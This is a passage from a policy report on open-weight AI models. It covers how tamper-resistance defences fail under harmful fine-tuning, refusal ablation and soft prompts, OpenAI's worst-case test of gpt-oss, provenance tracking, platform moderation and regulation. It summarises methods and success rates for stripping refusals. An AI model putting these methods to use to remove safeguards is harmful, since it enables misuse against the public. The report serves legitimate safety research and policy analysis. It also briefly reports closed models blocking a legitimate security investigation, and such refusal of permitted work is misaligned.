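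TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score to 0.76, the clearest improvement, but it also made the model perform much worse in general. Before any attack, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 18%, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. Eight points of the loss came from failing to give answers in the required format, and the rest came from wrong answers. This weaker performance may also explain part of the drop in harmfulness, since the score depends partly on how specific and convincing a reply is.

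The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three models. Two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing, yet average harmfulness after deliberate attacks stayed at 0.70 or more. Four others left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the unprotected score on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

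These defences gave some protection against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues repeated some tests with short fine-tuning runs in which only a small part of the data was harmful. After careful tuning, a defence called Booster reduced harmfulness on Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, harmfulness was still 0.82 or higher with both of the defences they tuned this way. Booster might therefore help a company that runs a fine-tuning service, because it can limit how long customers train and what data they use, but not the developer of an open-weight model.

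Defences against tampering have often performed worse in outside tests than their developers claimed. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while the best result in tests by other researchers was several hundred steps.

### Attacks that avoid fine-tuning

In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues showed that an attacker may not need to fine-tune a protected model. TAR and SEAM assume that the attacker will train the model on harmful examples. But most models already contain the information needed to answer many harmful requests, so an attacker only has to stop them refusing. The team tried refusal ablation, which edits the weights without gradient descent and so never triggers SEAM's trap. The table gives the percentage of requests to Llama 3.1 8B that received a harmful answer before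 and after the edit.

| Source of requests | No safeguard | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets. TAR did better, but its HarmBench result is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives 77% for what it describes as the same full search. TAR also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 68% to 47%.

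These figures again count a request as a success if any of the 96 edited versions of the model answered it. Kuo and colleagues also tested a single edit, which they chose in advance using separate requests. Against SEAM, that edit worked on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, but only 8% of HarmBench requests.

Supplying a fixed opening for the reply was again much less effective. It raised the success rate against SEAM by 4 to 9 percentage points and slightly lowered the rate against TAR on HarmBench. Better openings might do more. The team didn't test soft prompts, and neither TAR nor SEAM trains against them.

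### Training against refusal ablation

Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, ART repeatedly performs refusal ablation on the current model, choosing the layer where the edit makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the original weights to make those answers less likely in the edited version, while training the unedited model to keep refusing harmful requests. Developers can use ART alone or with other safeguards. The team tested it on Gemma 3 1B.

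| Existing safeguard | Ablation success without ART (%) | Ablation success with ART (%) | Harmless requests refused without ART (%) | Harmless requests refused with ART (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 49 | 0 | 11 |
| SEAM | 80 | 64 | 3 | 9 |
| TAR | 76 | 55 | 13.5 | 5 |

ART helped in every case, but the attack still worked on about half of the requests or more. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone reduced refusal ablation's success rate by 34 percentage points and did nothing against fine-tuning. With TAR added, fine-tuning succeeded on 43% of requests and ablation on 67%. This was the best balance of any combination the team tried, but an attacker can choose whichever method works better.

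ART has the same weakness as the other methods, because it prepares the model only for the attack it simulates. ReFAT already used a similar idea, and fine-tuning broke the ReFAT model in *TamperBench*. A developer could add more simulated attacks, but each one makes training more expensive and may further reduce the model's ability. Kuo and colleagues conclude that lasting protection will require removing the harmful knowledge itself, which existing unlearning methods rarely manage.

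## What can developers and hosting platforms do about a model they cannot recall?

Developers have most of their influence before they publish a model's weights. They can change the training data, test how dangerous the model becomes when someone alters it, or decide not to publish. After release, hosting platforms can remove altered copies and businesses can filter the replies their customers see, but neither step affects a person who already has the files.

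The developer of a closed model can also act after release. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading over three million times a month. OpenAI could publish a corrected version, but the old copies would still work and nobody would have to switch.

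Attackers can keep using any weakness found in a model that cannot be recalled. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, reports in *Security Stress Test* that one fixed piece of text could get DeepSeek-V4-Pro to answer many different harmful requests. A company that found such a text for its closed model could block it for every customer the same day.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open-weight models have usually tested safety by sending harmful requests to the finished model and counting refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this does not test the version an attacker would make from the released model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the researchers tried to build the most dangerous version they could. They assumed an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget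 of a million dollars or more, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

The team first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. This cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without lowering its score on a test of graduate-level science. They then trained it to search the web and answer questions about laboratory work in biology, and to solve 264 cybersecurity puzzles from hacking competitions.

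They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI's safety policy rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below that level, so an altered gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably be below it too.

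In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of the four main tests and scored lower on the other three. On further tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. Its lead over the other open-weight models was mostly small, but gpt-oss clearly beat all three, even before the extra training, on a test of finding mistakes in real laboratory procedures that are not online.

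The cybersecurity training made little difference. In five simulated computer networks, every model, including o3, failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. The altered gpt-oss did slightly better on the hardest puzzles, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Wallace and colleagues blame general weaknesses that more hacking practice did not fix, such as using time poorly and abandoning promising approaches too early.

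According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open-weight models but would not substantially advance them. OpenAI then released the models.

### Why the released version is the wrong one to test

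One of the biology tests asked for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. A developer who tested only the released version would have learned nothing about what the model knew.

A soft prompt might have revealed much of this at far lower cost. Wallace and colleagues say that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. A soft prompt can also remove refusals, and gpt-oss could already use a browser. A developer could therefore test with soft prompts first and, if the replies were already too dangerous, hold back the release without further testing.

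If tests with soft prompts revealed nothing alarming, the developer would still need to fine-tune the model, as it would when checking unlearning. Soft prompts would have added nothing to OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, because gpt-oss never refused in them. It is also unclear how well soft prompts work on a model as large as gpt-oss-120b, which has about 120 billion parameters. The largest model in the published tests described earlier had 70 billion.

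### How far to trust the result

The study could have underestimated the danger, because a patient attacker might do better than Wallace and colleagues did. They acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that they did not restore the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. However, they altered only gpt-oss and not its open-weight rivals, so the study probably overstates gpt-oss's lead over them.

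The study also provides some evidence on data filtering. Besides removing hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data, OpenAI had cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut, after training both to stop refusing. The two models did about equally well in biology, so the cut seems to have achieved little. This doesn't contradict the success of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything on the subject, because a model trained on half as much material about a topic may still learn most of it.

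A bigger problem with comparing each new model to the ones already available is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose every release scores three points higher than the best earlier open-weight model on a test of dangerous knowledge. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after ten releases the score has risen by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this themselves and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, meaning what the model could help someone do regardless of what else is available.

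Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make a similar criticism in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion piece that Transformer published in March 2026. They call OpenAI's standard "a moving target" and object that the company applied its own framework without outside oversight. SecureBio helped with the tests and other outside groups gave feedback, but OpenAI alone decided whether the results were good enough.

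The conclusion is also dated. In 2026, UK and US government institutes tested a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for leading US models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to Forkast. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could finish any of the simulated network attacks unaided, though the networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a warning that open models' growing cyber abilities create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

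### How many developers publish such tests?

Major developers report few precautions against tampering with their models. Casper and colleagues read the technical report for the most popular 2025 model from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face. Only the gpt-oss report described a test of what the model could do after tampering. Six reports mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracking copies. Developers may have done some of this without reporting it.

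There is little sign of improvement since then. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss but published no comparable evaluation. The Indian Express's report on the October 2026 release of Kimi K3.1 Pro mentions no test of whether an attacker could train the missing hacking skills back in.

Large American companies say they do test their open models, but they give few details. Google told the Financial Times that its open models undergo "rigorous internal safety evaluations", but did not say whether these include altered versions. A person close to Meta said the company assesses its models before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce that risk enough. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* carried both statements in May 2026.

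Outside researchers can do some of the missing testing, as when TamperBench tested 21 models, but usually only after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues report that some developers' licences and technical restrictions obstruct good-faith safety tests, and that some major developers don't consistently promise not to take legal action against the testers.

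### Measures other than testing

Training a model to resist attack has not worked reliably so far. Developers and others have several other ways to limit the harm, but few of these restrict someone who runs the model at home.

| Measure | Who applies it | Effect on a person running the model at home |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case testing | Developer | None, unless the developer then changes the model or withholds it |
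| Filtering the training data | Developer | The person must supply the missing knowledge or train it back in |
| Staged release | Developer | The person has to wait for the weights |
| Provenance tracking | Developers, platforms and researchers | None, though it may help to trace copies that the person shares |
| Filters on a hosted service | The business that runs the service | None |
| Removing altered copies | Hosting platform | New copies become harder to find, but downloaded ones still work |

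In a staged release, a developer offers the model as a hosted service, or to a small group of testers, before publishing the weights. The delay gives the developer time to notice unexpected uses and change its plans. How much this helps depends on how the developer uses the time. The institutes that tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Forkast reports that Moonshot published the weights anyway on 27 July 2026. The hosted stage for the next version, the filtered K3.1 Pro, lasted less than two weeks.

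A developer also can't learn from a hosted stage how well the model resists soft prompts, because customers can send only text. To find out, it would have to give trusted testers the weights or run the attacks itself. It could also open a fine-tuning service during this stage. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using such a service as a trial run would have reason not to restrict the training data, so that it could see what people do with the model when nobody stops them.

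Developers could instead publish only some of the weights. In a split deployment, users run some of the model's layers on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest on a server. A soft prompt attack needs gradients through every layer, so withholding some would hinder it. But attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion, and nobody knows how much of a large model a developer would have to hide. The two machines also have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Developers could also encrypt the whole model, but current methods work only on models with tens of millions of parameters, far too few for a modern chat model. Neither arrangement would be an open-weight release, since users couldn't run the full model on their own.

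### Tracing copies

Provenance tracking means working out which model a file came from and what people have done to it since. A developer can mark a model before release with a secret fingerprint, as described earlier, or with a faint pattern in the weights. Casper and colleagues report that existing watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as fine-tuning, quantisation or merging two models.

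Researchers can also compare the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other. One comparison takes little computing, but checking every pair among 10,000 models takes about 50 million comparisons, and Hugging Face may receive thousands of new models in a day. Current methods also work poorly on models with several parents.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use models without safeguards, uses uploaders' descriptions to trace models to the models and datasets they came from, rather than comparing weights. If a model comes from a base without refusal training and its new training data have had the refusals removed, it probably won't refuse either. A program uses these connections to estimate which models lack safeguards, starting from a few that the researchers have already classified. A platform could use the results to choose which models to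 check first, although uploaders can leave out the description.

None of these methods would detect someone using a soft prompt, because a soft prompt doesn't change the weights the developer published. A hash check would still confirm that the file is genuine.

### Filters on hosted models

A business that offers an open-weight model to customers can run a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model and replies before they reach the customer. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish models for this purpose. Customers can't turn this filter off because it runs on the business's servers. Checking replies is especially useful against hidden vectors, which can make a harmless-looking request produce a harmful answer.

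Like refusal training, filters make mistakes and can block people with good reasons to ask, such as the Hugging Face investigators mentioned earlier. A business can reduce this problem by choosing filters to suit its customers, since a homework service and a security company don't need the same ones.

A business can technically offer a model without a filter. In September 2026, SC Media reported that a company had begun selling access, through a web page and a programming interface, to open-weight models with their safeguards removed. It markets the service to security professionals who need to reproduce attacks. Its customers don't have to download or alter anything, so they need even less skill than people who run such models at home.

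Buyers therefore have to check the service as well as the model. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Saad Hossain, who led the TamperBench study, argues that governments should assess AI more rigorously before buying it for health care, education and other public services.

### How many altered models are there?

Thousands are available to download, but the published counts measure different things.

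| Source and date | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Casper, November 2025 | Models on Hugging Face trained to lack safeguards | About 7,000 |
| Özcan and colleagues, March 2026 | Altered models on Hugging Face | Thousands, including hundreds made from gpt-oss |
| NPR, May 2026 | Models on Hugging Face altered by refusal ablation | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| Financial Times, May 2026 | Models made with one particular program | Over 3,500, with 13 million downloads |

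The first figure comes from Casper's 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, and the third from an NPR story that WXXI News carried as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The Financial Times got its numbers from the program's creator, who has an interest in showing that it is popular. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, a study of such models, drew on 8,608 repositories, the folders in which Hugging Face stores models.

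The counts overlap, so they can't be added together. They also don't measure how many people use altered models, because one person may download a model several times, automated systems also download models, and many repositories may hold compressed copies of the same model. The tenfold growth in NPR's figures is more informative because it covers one method on one site. The method has become much easier to use. Financial Times journalists removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware.

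### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) allow it to remove any content that concerns it, including models, at its sole discretion. The content policy bans sexual material that involves minors or is made without the subject's consent. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record of the rules as of August 2026, adds that uploaders must take steps to minimise the risk that a model could generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face can suspend the accounts of users who break the rules, and it reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as the technology changes.

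The clauses that ConductAtlas quotes don't mention models that no longer refuse requests. The duty to minimise risk could cover many of them, since a model that never refuses may well write terrorist propaganda. Even so, Hugging Face seems to tolerate them, as thousands remain on the site, many under names that advertise the change.

Hugging Face has also been slow to remove models that clearly break its rules. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* described image models that another platform, Civitai, had banned under pressure from payment processors. Users had copied them to Hugging Face to preserve them, and they were still there more than a week after the report. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that when journalists sent links to some of the worst examples, Hugging Face removed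 only some of them and did not ban the main uploaders. These models generate images rather than text, and Hugging Face may have improved since, but the case suggests that it relied heavily on outsiders to find violations.

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, notes in *Hugging Face* that the platform works with a security company to scan models for malicious code. The scan protects people who download a model from attacks on their computers, but it doesn't test whether the model refuses harmful requests. Hugging Face could usefully add the integrity check described earlier. It already holds the official releases and many of the copies, so it could compare their embedding tables automatically.

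Removing altered models would do some good even though copies survive elsewhere. People with little technical skill depend on finding a ready-made model through a simple search, and each extra step will deter some of them. But the Civitai case shows how quickly users can move a collection, and the creator of the program behind many altered language models told NPR that he is preparing for platforms to remove them. A ban would also affect legitimate users, and NPR's interviewees mention police forces that might simulate terrorist plots and researchers who study cyberattacks. A platform could instead allow such uses by requiring people to identify themselves before downloading the riskiest models.

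### Has anyone misused a soft prompt?

None of the misuse in these reports involved a soft prompt. NPR describes people on X who said they had used altered models to make pornography, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research explosives. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended a program that removes refusals to a user who wanted help with scam calls. These are anecdotes, and some are only boasts, but every method mentioned changes the model's weights.

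Soft prompt misuse would be hard to detect, because a person who trained a soft prompt at home would leave no altered model for researchers to count and no record with the developer. But most criminals would find it easier to download an altered model.

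## Should governments restrict openly customisable models?

Governments have a stronger case for testing the most capable open-weight models before release than for banning open weights. A ban would deprive many legitimate users of cheap, private models, and it could not recall the copies people already have. Existing laws mostly place duties on large developers or punish people who commit crimes with AI. They rarely apply to someone who only alters a model, and none of the laws described here mentions soft prompts.

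### What does an altered model add?

Policymakers often judge open models by their marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of fraud and 20 succeed with the tools they have. If 23 succeed after a new open model comes out, the marginal risk is the three extra frauds. This measure keeps governments from blaming a model for providing information already in libraries. But the result depends on the baseline, which can include public information, older open models, closed models or all of these.

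The first official US study of the question followed President Biden's order on AI, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published it in July 2024. The agency compared open models with closed models and other existing technology, and concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time. It did not rule out future restrictions, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and be ready to act on it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

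California has since put a version of the marginal-risk test into law. The state's frontier AI act, SB 53, concerns catastrophic risks, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says it excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose model). A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to another model that gives the same one. This avoids the problem with OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open models, where every release raises the baseline for the next.

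### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability. The best open model in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind. For AI abilities in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months.

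An open model that trails closed models by several months can still add risk, even when the baseline includes those closed models. A criminal who uses a closed model has to get past its refusals and avoid having their account closed. An open model with the same ability and none of those controls is more useful to that person.

Capability tests can hide this difference. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK and US government institutes, compared Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards the testers had turned off, which ordinary customers can't do. The results therefore measure how capable the models are, but not how much each would help a criminal.

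K3 was moderately better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2, the best older open model. It scored 32% on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, against 24% for GLM-5.2, and on average got six steps further in the simulated network attack described earlier. In the software test, K3 never reached the most serious outcome, where the attacker can run whatever code it likes on the target. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

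Price also affects what an attacker can do. In AISI's tests, a long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was weaker than the others, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would reach that level between August and November. AISI cautioned that its figures could not predict this, and K3 was still well short of that level in July. The tests also covered only hacking, so they don't show how long defenders would have in biology.

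Criminals already use open models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike found hackers using a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Estimating the marginal risk would also require knowing how many of those attacks would have failed without the model.

### The case against prohibition

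On 24 July 2026, technology companies published Microsoft's letter against prohibition, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, 77 organisations had signed it by the time Anthropic replied three days later. The copy on Microsoft's site now lists more than 200 signatories, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. Their best argument is that defenders need models of similar ability if attackers have advanced AI, and that relying on a few closed models means that a breach or failure in one could affect everyone. Outsiders can also find and fix flaws in an open model that they could not examine in a closed one.

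Hugging Face's response to the break-in of July 2026 supports this argument. The closed models that blocked its investigation included Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News. The company used open-weight models instead, and a ban on them could have left it without a suitable tool in an emergency.

Developers of closed models could instead give trusted defenders a less restricted version. Anthropic already does this with Mythos Preview, which it provides to selected organisations for defensive security work. But an organisation may not have access when someone attacks it, and it may not have time to apply. The safeguards hindered even Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in AI.

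Security researchers have a similar need. Schwinn and Geisler could show that circuit breakers were weaker than they seemed because they could download the protected models and attack them. A government could preserve much of this research by restricting only the most capable new models, since most published soft prompt experiments used small ones. However, outside researchers would then struggle to check whether the results hold for the models that worry governments most.

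Opponents of restrictions also argue that a ban in one country would move users to another country's models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that if American companies stopped publishing weights, the many governments, universities and start-ups that can't afford closed models would build on Chinese ones. Alternatives can appear quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day under a permissive licence and promised access without borders.

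This is a good argument against an American ban. It is weaker against testing, because a developer whose model passes can still publish it.

Both sides of the debate have money at stake. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, hosting or products that depend on open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

### Anthropic's reply

Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never called for one. He described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

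Amodei disagreed with the letter on defence. He thinks wide access to powerful models is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and he is especially worried about biology. A capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly from materials that are easy to get, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The Hugging Face case doesn't resolve this concern about biology, because a company can often repair software in days.

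He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. An article in Tech Policy Press similarly argues that developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights.

Even opponents of restrictions might accept part of this. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* objects to singling out open models, arguing that security concerns apply to AI in general. A test that applied to every powerful model would address that objection, but it would still be the kind of regulation Cato tends to oppose.

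The same test would be harder for an open model to pass, because its developer can't count on filters and monitoring after release. That difference is real, so a fair test would have to reflect it.

Testing also needs cooperation between countries. Amodei acknowledges that testing would work only if China took part, and thinks a limited agreement on biological weapons may be possible because it would also serve China's interests. Without an agreement, a country that tested its own developers' models still could not stop its citizens from downloading models released elsewhere.

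Leading American AI companies want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate on security threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that any company using the exemption should have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations. This would give developers a reason to accept testing and give businesses an alternative to Chinese models. It would reduce the risk only if the evaluators tested altered versions of the models and could stop a release.

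### Should removable safeguards count?

Some security experts think regulators should ignore an open model's refusal training. Justin Cappos told CBS News that the safeguards of open models are "effectively meaningless", and Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, said that every open-weight model has an altered version that doesn't refuse. The strongest form of the argument is that a developer shouldn't get permission to publish a dangerous model by adding a protection that attackers will remove.

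The experiments with soft prompts, fine-tuning and refusal ablation mostly support this view. AISI didn't need those methods with DeepSeek V4-Pro. When the model refused a hacking task, trying again a few times was usually enough to get it to comply.

Supporters of safeguards reply that most people use a model without altering it. Refusals can discourage someone who asks for harmful material on impulse, and they help a school or business that runs an unaltered copy. Some safeguards, such as filtering the training data, are also harder to undo than refusal training.

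Both views can be right, because they concern different harms. A regulator assessing whether a model could help a determined group make a weapon should assume that the group will remove the refusals. The regulator should still give refusal training some weight when estimating everyday harms, such as bad advice to a distressed teenager. Decisions about whether to allow a release mainly concern the gravest risks, so the sceptics are right about those decisions.

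### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Its timetable allows the European Commission to fine developers of these models from 2 August 2026. The Act covers any model that a company places on the EU market, including American and Chinese models.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts developers of some open models from preparing technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. To qualify, developers must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and share it, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

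The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including with adversarial attacks, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to keep the model secure. The Act doesn't forbid publishing such a model's weights, but a developer that relies on refusal training to reduce the risk would have trouble showing that the reduction lasts after release.

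The Act has little effect on people who alter models. Under Commission guidelines published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Refusal ablation and ordinary fine-tuning use a tiny fraction of that.

### The United States

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary system in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing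 fraud and hacking laws.

The framework that followed in August covers only closed models. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials had told companies they were considering adding open-weight models. Nobody outside the process can check the wording because the government had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

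A voluntary system was unlikely to reach Chinese developers anyway. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes other measures that officials have considered. One from 2025 would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another would have put Chinese developers on a trade blacklist. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points.

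On 29 September, six companies also signed a one-page White House accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December. The accord includes monitoring models in use, which companies cannot do when people run a model at home.

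Congress has passed no law on open weights. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced on 23 July, would require companies that train the most powerful models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a related proposal would override, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. In September, the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing.

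Another bill, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, moved forward in early September. It would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Global Times' *GT Voice*, an editorial in Chinese state media, calls this a double standard. The summaries of the bill mention no restriction on publishing or altering a model.

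Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November but that their plans for AI are still unclear. Lau and colleagues expect that states may act sooner.

### State laws

California's SB 53 is the most relevant state law in force. Governor Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *SB 53*, 2025), and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to developers that also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

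The law treats open and closed models alike. The catastrophic risks it covers include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction and harm that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The developer of an open model may never learn of an incident on someone else's computer, so the state learns less from these reports about open models than about closed ones.

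SB 53 counts the computing used in later fine-tuning towards the threshold, but it defines developers by the computing they themselves have used or plan to use. Someone who downloads a very large model and removes its refusals on one machine is therefore not a developer under the law. New York and Illinois also have laws on frontier AI, and the proposal in Congress would replace all three.

### China

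China's main rules on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that runs a chatbot there must control its content and, in many cases, register the service and pass a security assessment. The rules don't cover a developer that only publishes weights abroad. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that Chinese companies treated such releases as research tools. It also cites an analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of them.

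That may soon change. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed to ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report that the draft could also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. Publishing weights on an international platform makes them available abroad, so a broad version of the rule could end open releases of the country's best models.

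Chinese companies have already become more careful. Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights, and Tencent, like Moonshot, reduced its new model's hacking ability. DeepSeek wrote in a safety report that it may stop publishing the weights of a model that reaches or exceeds its risk limits, unless its own analysis shows a margin of safety. If the draft becomes law, the argument that American limits would push everyone towards Chinese open models will be weaker.

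The table shows whom the main rules reach.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Developer | Person who alters a model | Host | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with some parts still to come | Yes, with fewer duties for some open models | Only after very large changes | Yes, if it offers a finished AI product | Some professional uses |
| US order of 2 June 2026 | In force | Voluntary, and so far only for closed models | No | No | Yes, if they use AI for computer crime |
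| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, above 10²⁶ calculations | Only if they use that much computing themselves | No | No |
| China's 2023 rules | In force | Only if it runs a public service in China | Only if they run a public service in China | Yes, for public services in China | Few direct duties |
| China's proposed export ban | Draft | Yes, if it exports a model covered by the ban | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

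### Liability for altering a model

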